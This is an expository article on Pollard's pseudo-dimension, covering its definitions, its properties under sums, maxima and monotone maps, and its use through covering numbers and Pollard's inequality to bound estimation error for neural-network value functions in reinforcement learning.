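# Pollard's Pseudo-Dimension and Its Use in Bounding the Error and Regret of Neural-Network Value Functions

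## What problem does the pseudo-dimension solve?

The pseudo-dimension is a whole number, possibly infinite, that measures how flexible a set of real-valued functions is. The statistician David Pollard introduced it as an extension of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which applies only to functions with yes-or-no outputs. Both help determine when a function that fits a sample of data well will also do well on new data. The pseudo-dimension matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, because neural networks there predict a number, the total reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Many bounds on the error of those predictions, and on the reward the agent loses by relying on them, depend on the network's pseudo-dimension.

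### Choosing a function by its sample error

*Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2025) gives the example of predicting how many hectares will burn in a region from a few measurements of it. Suppose a forestry office wants to make this prediction and has m past records, drawn independently from one distribution. It fixes in advance a function class F, the set of functions it will choose from, such as all functions that one neural-network architecture can compute. The office scores each prediction with a loss, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The true error err(f) of a function f is its average loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can observe. The sample error errₘ(f) is its average loss over the m records. The standard learning rule picks the function f̂ in F with the smallest sample error.

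If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its sample error equals its true error on average, but the sample error of f̂ is too low on average because f̂ was selected using the same data. On every sample, errₘ(f̂) is at most errₘ(f) for each f in F, so the expected value of errₘ(f̂) is at most the smallest true error in the class. The true error of f̂ is at least that smallest value.

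The bias can be large. Suppose a thousand functions give yes/no answers that amount to independent fair coin flips, so that each has a true error of 1/2. The probability that a given function gets all ten records in a sample right is 1/1,024, but the probability that at least one of the thousand does is about 62%. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the extreme case of a function that stores the answers in the sample and outputs "no" everywhere else. Its sample error is zero at any sample size, while its true error in the book's example is 1/2.

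Sutherland shows the milder, more common version by fitting polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line has a mean squared error of 1.71 on the sample and 1.22 on fresh data. At degree 3, the errors are 0.23 and 0.34. At degree 9, the sample error falls to 0.07, but the error on fresh data rises to 3.08. By degree 14, the sample error is 0.00 and the error on fresh data exceeds 778,000.

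These figures show two kinds of error. Approximation error is the gap between the best function in F and the best predictor of any form. The straight line has approximation error because no line follows a cubic, and more data will not reduce it. Estimation error is the gap between f̂ and the best function in F, and it comes from having only a finite sample. The polynomial of degree 14 has only estimation error, because its class contains the right cubic but the learner failed to find it. A bigger class generally lowers approximation error and raises estimation error. The pseudo-dimension and similar measures bound only estimation error.

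### The bound for a finite class

Let f⋆ be the best function in F. Since f̂ has the smallest sample error, errₘ(f̂) ≤ errₘ(f⋆), and it follows that

err(f̂) − err(f⋆) ≤ [err(f̂) − errₘ(f̂)] + [errₘ(f⋆) − err(f⋆)].

The bracket with f⋆ is easy to control because f⋆ does not depend on the sample, so errₘ(f⋆) is an average of m independent losses. The bracket with f̂ is harder because the choice of f̂ depends on all the records, so its losses on them are not independent (Sutherland, 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*). The usual solution is to prove uniform convergence, which means that sample error is close to true error for every function in F simultaneously. This covers f̂ no matter how the learner chose it.

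For a finite class the proof needs two standard facts. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then for one fixed f

P( |errₘ(f) − err(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The union bound adds that the probability of at least one bad event is no more than the sum of the probabilities of all of them. With |F| functions in the class,

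P( |errₘ(f) − err(f)| > ε for some f in F ) ≤ 2|F| exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for m gives the sample size that suffices:

m ≥ log(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²), with log the natural logarithm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's sample error is then within ε of its true error, and the true error of f̂ is within 2ε of that of the best function in the class.

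With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 2,120 records for a class of 1,000 functions, compared with 738 for a single function and 3,501 for a million. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the class size, which makes it possible to learn from large classes. Improving accuracy increases it much faster, since halving ε quadruples the number of records needed.

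Even the logarithm of the number of functions can be too large to give a useful bound. Sutherland considers a neural network stored in 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. There are at most 2 to the power of 800 million such networks, and the logarithm of that is about 555 million. To guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.2 with a probability of only 50%, the bound requires some 28 billion examples. The bound is this loose because the union bound adds up the functions' failure probabilities and ignores how similar the functions are. Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter make nearly the same predictions, so a sample that gives a poor error estimate for one also gives a poor estimate for the other.

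### Infinite classes, shattering and the VC dimension

When F is infinite, log|F| is infinite and the bound gives no information. In practice, a computer stores each parameter in 64 bits, so the class is finite. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to get a rough estimate, but they note that the estimate depends on the machine's number format. Switching from 64 bits to 32 would halve the main term of the bound, although the learning problem would be the same.

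A better answer starts from what the functions do on the sample. For example, a threshold function on the real line outputs 1 when x ≥ a and 0 otherwise, for some real number a. There are infinitely many such functions, but on ten distinct points they produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of 0s and 1s, because the pattern depends only on how many of the points lie below a. Threshold functions with the same pattern have the same error on that sample.

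A class of yes/no rules shatters a set of points if it can produce every pattern of yes and no on them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point, since the threshold can be placed on either side of it, but they shatter no pair, since a threshold that gives yes on the smaller point also gives yes on the larger. Sutherland (2025) shows in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that half-spaces in d dimensions, the yes/no rules that cut space with a flat boundary, have VC dimension d + 1.

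The VC dimension does not just count parameters, though these examples might suggest it does. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the example of the yes/no functions defined by the sign of sin(ωt). They have a single parameter, ω, but can shatter sets of any size, so their VC dimension is infinite.

The VC dimension is useful because of a result known as the Sauer-Shelah lemma. If a class has VC dimension d, it produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m ≥ d points, where e ≈ 2.718. The number of patterns thus grows like a power of m and not like 2^m, and its logarithm can take the place of log|F|. Sutherland derives that the largest amount by which true error exceeds sample error, over the whole class, is on average at most

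√( (2d/m)(log m + 1 − log d) ).

For thresholds and 10,000 records this comes to about 0.045, whatever the distribution of the data. Mohri also gives a lower bound. For any learning algorithm and any class with d > 1, there is a distribution on which the estimation error exceeds √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. A class of yes/no functions can therefore be learned under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

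None of this carries over directly to functions that output real numbers. The constant functions f(x) = c, with c between 0 and 1, take infinitely many values on a single point, so the number of patterns is infinite, even though fitting one only requires estimating an average, one of the easiest tasks in statistics. Covering numbers avoid this problem by counting the fewest functions needed to come close to every function in the class on the sample. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *The Pseudo-Dimension and Fat-Shattering Dimension*, ask whether some analogue of the VC dimension can bound covering numbers. The pseudo-dimension is such an analogue. It turns each real value back into a yes or no by checking whether the value is above or below a threshold set for that point.

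### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

In reinforcement learning, the outputs are naturally real numbers. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1. The next state s′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward after t steps by γ^t. Some authors instead fix a horizon of H steps and add up the rewards without discounting.

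The value function V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Neither can exceed 1/(1 − γ). An optimal policy achieves the highest value in every state, and one always exists in this model when there are finitely many states and actions. V⋆ and Q⋆ denote the value function and Q-function of an optimal policy.

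*Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses navigation as its simplest example, and a corridor of three cells, called left, middle and goal, is enough here. The agent can step left or right, and stepping left from the left cell leaves it where it is. Any action in the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other actions give no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of a cell under the best policy is 0.9 to the power of its distance from the goal, which is 1 for the goal, 0.9 for the middle cell and 0.81 for the left cell.

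The Bellman operator T computes these values without searching through policies. It turns one estimate Q of the Q-function into the next by looking one step ahead:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Starting from zero everywhere and applying T again and again gives the following estimates in the corridor.

| State and action | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
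|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, either action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle, right | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middle, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Left, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |

The reward spreads backwards from the goal by one step per round. After four rounds the table equals Q⋆, and further rounds change nothing because Q⋆ is the only function that T maps to itself. The table converges to Q⋆ in general, not just in this example, because each application of T multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ.

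An agent with an estimate Q can act greedily, taking the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if Q is within ε of Q⋆ everywhere, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. With γ = 0.9 that is 20ε, so a small error may cause a much larger loss, though it doesn't always. In the corridor, the closest action values in any one state are 0.81 and 0.729, in the left cell, so any estimate with errors below 0.04 still leads to the best action everywhere.

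A table can represent Q for three cells, but a robot whose state is a camera image needs a neural network, and sampled transitions replace the exact expectation in T. Each round then becomes a regression. For each observed state and action, the target is the reward plus γ times the highest value that the current network assigns to the next state, and the learner picks the network that fits these targets best. This is the forestry office's problem again, with real-valued outputs, and the pseudo-dimension of the network class bounds its estimation error. Unlike in the forestry problem, the targets depend on the previous estimate, so the error of one round enters the next.

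### Where the data come from, and what counts as a loss

How useful such a regression is to the agent depends on which states and actions are in the data. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three settings. With a simulator, which they call a generative model, the learner can sample the next state from any state and action. In offline learning, it gets a fixed dataset that some other policy collected. If nobody in the corridor data ever stepped right from the middle cell, the learner can't find out from any amount of such data that this step leads to the goal. In online learning, the agent gathers data by acting and sees only the states it reaches. It has to explore deliberately, because random behaviour may collect the relevant information too slowly.

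The measure of success also differs. Suboptimality is the value of a comparison policy, usually the best one, minus the value of the learned policy. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy ε-accurate if this gap is at most ε in every state. Regret covers the whole course of learning. If the agent follows policies π₁ to π_K over K episodes, each starting from state s₀, its regret is the sum of V⋆(s₀) − V^π(s₀) over all K policies.

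Suppose the agent starts in the left cell, walks left for 20 episodes and then plays optimally for 80. Its regret is 20 × 0.81 = 16.2, while its final policy has a suboptimality of zero. Low regret yields a good policy, since a policy drawn uniformly at random from the K the agent played has an expected suboptimality of regret divided by K. But an agent can find an excellent policy and still have high regret, because it may have played many poor policies while exploring. With a simulator or a fixed dataset, mistakes during learning do no harm, so suboptimality is the natural measure, though some papers on offline learning call it regret.

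## How is the pseudo-dimension defined?

### Points and thresholds

Let F be a class of real-valued functions on some set of inputs. F shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every way of labeling each point "above" or "below", some function f in F has f(xᵢ) > rᵢ at exactly the points labeled "above". Such thresholds are called witnesses because they prove that F shatters the points. The pseudo-dimension Pdim(F) is the size of the largest set that F shatters, or infinity if F shatters sets of every size.

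The thresholds can differ from point to point, but the same ones must work for all 2^m patterns. The constant functions f(x) = c, with c between 0 and 1, show why this matters. With a threshold of 1/2, c = 1 lies above and c = 0 below, so the constants shatter any one point. They cannot shatter two points with thresholds r₁ ≤ r₂, because the pattern "below at the first point, above at the second" requires c ≤ r₁ and c > r₂. If r₁ is the larger threshold, the opposite pattern fails. The constants therefore have pseudo-dimension 1, which fits how easy they are to learn. If the thresholds could change with the pattern, the constants would shatter every set, since one could set the threshold low wherever the pattern requires "above" and high everywhere else.

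Authors differ on whether a value equal to the threshold counts as above it, but both conventions give the same dimension. Shattering m points takes only 2^m functions, one for each pattern. At a given point, let u be the smallest value among the functions that should be above the threshold, and l the largest among those that should be below. Then u is greater than l, so the threshold can be set halfway between them, where none of the 2^m functions equals it. Several proofs below rely on this.

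### The region under the graph

The second definition uses the VC dimension. Each function f in F defines a yes/no rule on pairs (x, t), where x is an input and t is a real number. The answer is yes if t < f(x). The pairs that get a yes form the region under the graph of f, called the subgraph of f. The pseudo-dimension of F is the VC dimension of the class of all these rules.

The two definitions agree. If F shatters x₁, …, xₘ with witnesses r₁, …, rₘ, then the subgraph rules shatter the m pairs (xᵢ, rᵢ), because both statements require the same inequalities. Conversely, suppose the subgraph rules shatter m pairs (xᵢ, tᵢ). The tᵢ are witnesses for the xᵢ as long as the xᵢ are distinct. They must be distinct, because if two of the pairs were (x, t) and (x, t′) with t < t′, some f in F would have to satisfy both f(x) ≤ t and f(x) > t′, which is impossible.

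### From Pollard to learning theory

The subgraph form is the older one. In *Convergence of Stochastic Processes*, Pollard (1984) used a close variant of the subgraph, the region between a function and zero. He required that the number of subsets these regions can pick out of m points grow no faster than a power of m. Richard Dudley later called classes with this kind of property VC-subgraph classes, hence the other common name for the pseudo-dimension, VC-subgraph dimension.

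Pollard's 1990 lecture notes gave a more geometric description. The values of one function on n data points form a point in n-dimensional space, so a class of functions forms a set of points. Pollard looked for the largest number m of coordinates in which this set can surround some centre, meaning that it contains a point for each of the 2^m combinations of above and below the centre in those coordinates. The coordinates of the centre are the witness thresholds.

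David Haussler brought the pseudo-dimension into learning theory in a 1992 paper. The standard model, Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" learning, dealt with yes/no concepts. Haussler extended it to real-valued predictions and general losses, with neural networks as a main application. His sample-size bounds replace the log|F| term in the bound for a finite class F with the pseudo-dimension times a logarithmic factor.

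Both forms of the definition and both names are still in use. Szepesvári and Chandak (2023), in *Covering Number Estimates*, define the VC-subgraph dimension and give "Pollard pseudo dimension" as another name for it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use the witness form to study how language models learn from pairwise preferences. Some papers, such as *Monte Carlo Algorithms for Optimal Stopping and Statistical Learning*, use "VC dimension" for real-valued classes too. Statisticians sometimes report the index of a class, which is the smallest size at which it shatters no set, one more than the dimension.

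### Straight lines

The affine functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b, are the simplest class with more than one parameter. They shatter the points 0 and 1 with both thresholds at 0:

| Pattern at 0 and 1 | Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above, above | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| above, below | 1 − 2x | 1 | −1 |
| below, above | 2x − 1 | −1 | 1 |
| below, below | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Any other thresholds would also work, because a line can pass through any two prescribed values at two different points.

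No three points work. Let x₁ < x₂ < x₃. The middle point is a weighted average of the outer two, x₂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₃ for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Every affine function then satisfies

f(x₂) = λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₃).

Suppose the class shatters the three points with thresholds r₁, r₂, r₃, and none of the eight functions equals a threshold at the corresponding point. Some function is above the thresholds at the outer points and below the threshold at the middle one. For that function, r₂ > f(x₂) > λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₃. Another function has the opposite pattern, and the same steps give r₂ < λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₃. These two inequalities contradict each other, so the class cannot shatter the three points, and its pseudo-dimension is exactly 2.

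When the thresholds are plotted, a chord joins the outer two. If the middle threshold lies on or below the chord, any line that passes above both outer thresholds must also pass above the middle one. If the middle threshold lies above the chord, any line that passes below the outer two must also pass below the middle one.

### Linear classes in general

The same argument works for any vector space of functions, that is, any class that contains all weighted sums of its members. A vector space of functions of dimension d has pseudo-dimension d, a result Haussler credits to Dudley.

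To see that it cannot be larger, suppose the space shatters d + 1 points. The list of values (f(x₁), …, f(x_{d+1})) depends linearly on f, so these lists fill a subspace of dimension at most d inside a space of dimension d + 1. There must then be weights w₁, …, w_{d+1}, not all zero, such that

w₁f(x₁) + … + w_{d+1}f(x_{d+1}) = 0 for every f in the space.

For straight lines, the weights are λ, −1 and 1 − λ. Choose a function f that lies above the threshold wherever wᵢ is positive and below it wherever wᵢ is negative. Then no term wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) is negative and at least one is positive, so their sum is positive. Since the terms wᵢf(xᵢ) sum to zero, the sum of the wᵢrᵢ must be negative. By the same argument, a function with the opposite pattern implies that the sum of the wᵢrᵢ is positive, which is a contradiction.

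The pseudo-dimension of a d-dimensional vector space of functions is at least d. Let x₁ be a point where some function in the space is not zero. The functions that vanish at x₁ form a subspace of dimension d − 1. Repeating this step inside each new subspace gives d points such that only the zero function vanishes at all of them. Each function in the space is then determined by its values at these points, and because the space has dimension d, those values can be any list of d real numbers. The space therefore realises every pattern of values above and below any choice of thresholds.

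Polynomials of degree at most k form a vector space of dimension k + 1, so the classes Sutherland fitted, with maximum degrees 1, 3, 9 and 14, have pseudo-dimensions 2, 4, 10 and 15. Affine functions of n variables have pseudo-dimension n + 1. A table of Q-values has one free number per state-action pair, so its pseudo-dimension is 6 for the three-cell corridor. The class of Q-functions that are weighted sums of d fixed features has pseudo-dimension d, provided no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

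Some sources are off by one because of the constant term. Szepesvári and Chandak give d + 1 as an upper bound for the linear functions of d variables without a constant, which is valid but one more than the exact value. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) lists k + 1 as the exact pseudo-dimension of a k-dimensional vector space, but the correct value is k.

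Limiting the size of the weights cannot raise the pseudo-dimension, because a subset of a class never has a larger pseudo-dimension than the full class. For linear functions, such a limit does not lower it either. With all thresholds at 0, multiplying the 2^d functions that produce the patterns on d points by a small enough positive factor makes them meet the limit without changing the patterns. The pseudo-dimension therefore does not depend on the scale of the functions. Like the VC dimension, it also does not in general equal the number of parameters. The functions sin(ωt), which have one parameter, again give an infinite value.

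### Yes/no functions, shifts and clipping

For functions with values 0 and 1, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension. If such a class shatters a set in the VC sense, it also pseudo-shatters the set, with a threshold of 1/2 at every point. Conversely, if the class pseudo-shatters a set, each threshold must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise every function would fall on the same side of it. A function is then above the threshold exactly when its value is 1, so the class also shatters the set in the VC sense.

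Adding a fixed function g to every member of F also leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged, because the thresholds rᵢ work for F exactly when the thresholds rᵢ + g(xᵢ) work for the shifted class. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) combines this with the previous fact. It subtracts a fixed function of action and context from a class of yes/no functions derived from a set of policies, and concludes that the pseudo-dimension of the new class equals the VC dimension of the original.

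Composing every function in a class F with a fixed non-decreasing function h does not raise the pseudo-dimension. Suppose the functions h(f(x)) shatter m points, and choose one f in F for each above/below pattern. At each point, the chosen functions with h(f(x)) above the threshold have larger values of f(x) than the others, because h never decreases. A threshold between the two groups of values therefore works for F, so F shatters the same points. If h is strictly increasing, the same argument works in reverse and the two pseudo-dimensions are equal. If h is non-increasing, "above" and "below" swap, and the pseudo-dimension still does not rise.

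This rule applies to clipping in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms cap their estimates at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) uses functions of the form ζ(r·y + z), where r is a vector of K adjustable weights and ζ clips the result to the interval from 0 to B. The functions r·y form a vector space of dimension K, z is a fixed function of the input, and ζ never decreases, so the clipped class has pseudo-dimension at most K.

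The rule requires h to be monotone. The functions x − c, with c any real number, have pseudo-dimension 1, since raising c lowers the function everywhere. Their absolute values |x − c| have pseudo-dimension 2. At the points 0 and 1, with both thresholds set to 0.75, |x − c| is below the threshold at both points when c = 0.5, only at 0 when c = 0, and only at 1 when c = 1, and it is above the threshold at both when c = 5.

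The increase is limited when h changes direction only once. *A new method for estimation and model selection* (2014) lists a bound of 9.41 times the original dimension when h rises and then falls. Changing the sign of h does not affect the bound, so it also covers functions that fall and then rise, such as the square. The squared error of a prediction is found by subtracting the outcome, which is a fixed function of the record, and squaring the result, so the squared errors of a class F have pseudo-dimension at most 9.41 · Pdim(F).

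### Sums and products

The target in a value regression is a sum, r(s, a) + γV(s′). If the reward function is fixed, forming the target only rescales V and adds a fixed function, so the pseudo-dimension stays the same. But if the learner chooses both terms from function classes, the class of sums can have infinite pseudo-dimension even when each of the two classes has pseudo-dimension 1.

The sums of functions from two classes of pseudo-dimension 1 can form a class of infinite pseudo-dimension. Let h₁, h₂, … be a list of all functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at finitely many numbers and 0 elsewhere. Together they shatter every finite set. Define fₙ = 2n + hₙ and let gₙ be the constant −2n. The values of fₙ lie between 2n and 2n + 1, so each fₙ lies entirely below the next. A class ordered in this way cannot shatter two points. Shattering would require one function that exceeds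 the threshold only at the first point and another that exceeds it only at the second, but the higher function exceeds every threshold that the lower one does. The fₙ therefore have pseudo-dimension 1, and so do the constants gₙ. But fₙ + gₙ = hₙ, so the class of all sums contains every hₙ and has infinite pseudo-dimension.

The argument also works for bounded functions. Replacing 2n by 1 − 2^(−n) and multiplying hₙ by 2^(−n−2) keeps all the functions between −1 and 1. Products have the same problem. The exponentials of the fₙ and of the gₙ each form a class of pseudo-dimension 1, because the exponential function is strictly increasing, but their products include the exponential of every hₙ.

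Some published bounds conflict with this. A lemma in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) gives 32(d₁ log d₁ + d₂ log d₂) as a bound for both the sums and the products of two bounded classes with pseudo-dimensions d₁ and d₂. The lemma assumes that both dimensions are at least 6, but we can meet that condition by adding finitely many functions to each class in the example, and the sums still have infinite pseudo-dimension. *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) states a similar theorem, for both averages and maxima, about the fat-shattering dimension, a related measure that counts a pattern only if the functions clear the thresholds by a set margin. The average of fₙ and gₙ is hₙ/2, which contradicts the claim for averages. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* cites this theorem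 as a bound on the pseudo-dimension of sums.

Covering numbers avoid the problem. If every function in one class is within ε of at least one of N₁ functions on the sample, and every function in the other class is within ε of at least one of N₂ functions, then every sum is within 2ε of at least one of the N₁N₂ sums of these functions. So if two classes have finite pseudo-dimension, a learner can still learn their sums, even when the class of sums has infinite pseudo-dimension. A proof that needs only covering numbers can usually replace the faulty step with this argument. For neural networks, which add up many adjustable functions, researchers bound the pseudo-dimension by counting the patterns of the whole network directly.

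Some products are harmless. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) deals with a value function multiplied by an indicator that equals 1 if the recorded action is the one a policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. This product lets a learner judge a policy from data that other behaviour generated. It exceeds a non-negative threshold exactly when the indicator is 1 and the value function exceeds the threshold, so the patterns of the two factors determine the pattern of the product. The paper's bound is

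6(d_Π + d_V) · log(2eK(d_Π + d_V)),

where K is the number of actions, d_V is the pseudo-dimension of the value functions and d_Π is the Natarajan dimension of the policies, an extension of the VC dimension to choices among more than two options. Both dimensions must be at least 6. With both equal to 10 and four actions, the bound is about 729.

### The best of k action values

Maxima are also safe, and reinforcement learning needs them in every application of the Bellman operator, since the value of a state is the highest of its action values. Suppose a learner picks f₁, …, f_k from k classes, each with pseudo-dimension at most d. Their maximum exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one of them does. On m points with fixed thresholds, each class produces at most (em/d)^d patterns by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, and the k patterns together determine the pattern of the maximum. If the maxima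 shatter the m points, then

2^m ≤ (em/d)^(dk).

This fails once m reaches 2dk · log₂(3k), so the pseudo-dimension of the maxima is below that number. Attias and Kontorovich trace the counting argument to 1989 work by Anselm Blumer and colleagues.

The logarithm is unavoidable in general. Attias and Kontorovich prove that the class of maxima of k affine functions of d variables has fat-shattering dimension of order dk · log k when d is at least 4. Their bounds hold at every margin, so the pseudo-dimension has the same order.

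The bound assumes that the learner picks the k functions independently of one another. A tighter bound is possible when all the action values come from a single Q-function in a class with pseudo-dimension d. Together, m states and k actions give km points, on which the class produces at most (ekm/d)^d patterns. These determine the pattern of the maximum at the m states, so shattering the states requires 2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d. For two or more actions, the pseudo-dimension of the state values is then at most 2d · log₂(ek). With ten features and four actions, the first bound gives 286 and the second 68. If the learner uses a separate function for each action, the joint class has a pseudo-dimension of up to kd, and the two bounds nearly coincide.

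Both bounds can be far too high when there are few states. In the corridor, a value function is a list of three numbers, so the pseudo-dimension cannot exceed 3, but the second bound gives 29. For state spaces as large as the set of camera images, the second bound shows that taking the best action adds only a factor logarithmic in the number of actions. The same bound holds for the regression targets r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′), because adding a fixed reward and multiplying by γ do not change the pseudo-dimension.

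## How does it bound the gap between sample error and true error?

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound are enough to prove uniform convergence. The proof for an infinite class ends with the same two tools, but first it replaces the class with a finite set of functions, chosen so that every function in the class is close to at least one of them on the sample. The pseudo-dimension limits how large that set has to be.

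F is a class of functions with values between 0 and B. For each f in F, Ef is its true average and Eₘf is its average over m independent records. The goal is to bound the probability that |Eₘf − Ef| exceeds ε for at least one f in F. The functions can be predictions or losses, because the argument uses only their range and covering numbers.

### Covering numbers

The distance between two functions f and g on a sample is the average of |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| over the sample points. A set of functions from F is a cover of radius α if every function in F is within distance α of at least one function in the set. The covering number N(α) is the size of the smallest cover of radius α.

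Threshold functions illustrate the difference between covering a class and counting its patterns. On 10,000 distinct points they produce 10,001 patterns, one for each possible number of points below the threshold. Two functions whose numbers differ by 125 disagree on 125 of the 10,000 points, so their distance is 0.0125. At that radius, one threshold function covers its own pattern and the 125 patterns on either side, so 40 functions cover the whole class. On a million points there are a hundred times as many patterns, but 40 functions are still enough because the new patterns lie between the old ones.

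This depends on averaging the distance over the sample points. If the distance were instead the largest gap at any sample point, any two different threshold patterns would be at distance 1, and a cover of radius less than 1 would need all 10,001 patterns. For this stricter distance, Szepesvári and Chandak bound the logarithm of the covering number by an expression that contains d · log m, where d is the pseudo-dimension, so the bound grows with the sample size m.

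### The ghost sample

A cover on the sample does not directly bound the true averages, because two functions can agree on all m records and differ everywhere else. The proof therefore replaces the true average with the average over a second, independent sample of m records, called a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof.

Suppose some function in F has a gap above ε on the real sample, and pick one such function g. Since g does not depend on the ghost sample, its average there is an average of m independent values. If m ≥ 2B²/ε², Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound deviations, shows that this average is within ε/2 of Eg with probability at least 1/2. When it is, the averages of g on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. The probability of a gap above ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some function in F has averages more than ε/2 apart on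 the two samples. For smaller m, the final bound is larger than 1, so it holds trivially.

### Swapping records at random

Pair the i-th real record xᵢ with the i-th ghost record xᵢ′. Both come from the same distribution, so exchanging them does not change any probability. Now toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two records on heads. A swap reverses the sign of f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′), so the difference between the two averages has the same distribution as

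(1/m) · Σ σᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′) ),

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The tutorial *My first VC bound* uses the same random signs for yes/no errors.

If this sum is larger than ε/2 in absolute value, then the real records alone or the ghost records alone must give a signed average above ε/4. Both cases are equally likely, so the probability at most doubles again and the ghost sample drops out of the proof. What remains is four times the probability that

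|(1/m) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)| > ε/4 for some f in F.

The sample can now stay fixed while only the coin tosses are random. The signed average measures how closely the values of f follow a series of tosses. A class has large signed averages if, for most series of tosses, it contains a function whose values follow them closely.

### From the cover to Pollard's inequality

The argument uses a cover of radius ε/8 on the fixed sample. Replacing f with the nearest function in the cover changes the signed average by at most ε/8, so if some f has a signed average above ε/4, some function in the cover has one above ε/8. For a single function, each term σᵢf(xᵢ) lies between −B and B, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the signed average exceeds ε/8 by 2 exp(−mε²/(128B²)). The union bound multiplies this by the size of the cover.

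Together, these steps give Pollard's inequality:

P( |Eₘf − Ef| > ε for some f in F ) ≤ 8 · E[N(ε/8)] · exp(−mε²/(128B²)).

The inequality includes an expectation because the covering number depends on the sample. Munos and Szepesvári state it in this form in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (2008) and use it to analyse an algorithm that learns value functions by repeated regression. The factor 8 comes from doubling the probability twice, then once more for the two sides of Hoeffding's inequality.

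### Haussler's bound

Pollard's inequality is useful only if the covering number grows more slowly than the exponential term shrinks. David Haussler proved in 1995 that for a class with values in [0, B] and pseudo-dimension d,

N(α) ≤ e(d + 1) · (2eB/α)^d

on every sample of every size. The exponent is d, so the covering number behaves like that of a bounded region in d-dimensional space, where halving the radius multiplies the number of balls needed by about 2^d.

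The proof starts with yes/no functions of VC dimension d. A collection of these functions is separated if any two of them disagree on at least a fraction α of the sample. If no other function can be added without breaking the separation, the collection is a cover, because every function outside it is within α of a member. So it is enough to bound the size M of a separated collection.

A simple argument in *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) gives a slightly weaker bound. Draw k points from the sample at random. Two separated functions agree on all of them with probability at most (1 − α)^k, which is less than e^(−αk). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so if k is at least 2 log(M)/α, the union bound shows that some draw tells every pair apart. On those k points the collection produces M different patterns, but the Sauer-Shelah lemma allows at most (ek/d)^d. Hence

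M ≤ (ek/d)^d, with k ≈ 2 log(M)/α.

M appears on both sides, but the right-hand side grows only like a power of log M, so M is bounded. The bound does not involve the sample size m, because a small number of random points, independent of m, is enough to distinguish functions that disagree on a fixed fraction of the sample.

Solving for M gives a bound of order ((1/α) log(1/α))^d, which Richard Dudley found in 1978. Haussler removed the logarithm. The geometer Jiří Matoušek remarked that the argument in Haussler's original proof "looks like a magician's trick". *When are epsilon-nets small?* (Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy, 2017) gives a shorter proof that uses a learning algorithm.

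The algorithm sees the answers of an unknown function from the class at k random points and predicts its answers everywhere else. For a class of VC dimension d there is such an algorithm with an expected error below d/k. With k = 2d/(αq), Markov's inequality shows that the prediction disagrees with the unknown function on less than a fraction α/2 of the sample with probability at least 1 − q. Now let the unknown function be one of the M separated functions. If two of them give the same answers at the k points, the algorithm makes the same prediction for both, and that prediction cannot be within α/2 of each, because the two functions are at least α apart. For any draw of points, the algorithm can therefore succeed for at most one function per pattern, or at most (ek/d)^d = (2e/(αq))^d functions. On average it succeeds for at least (1 − q)M of them, so

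M ≤ (2e/(αq))^d / (1 − q).

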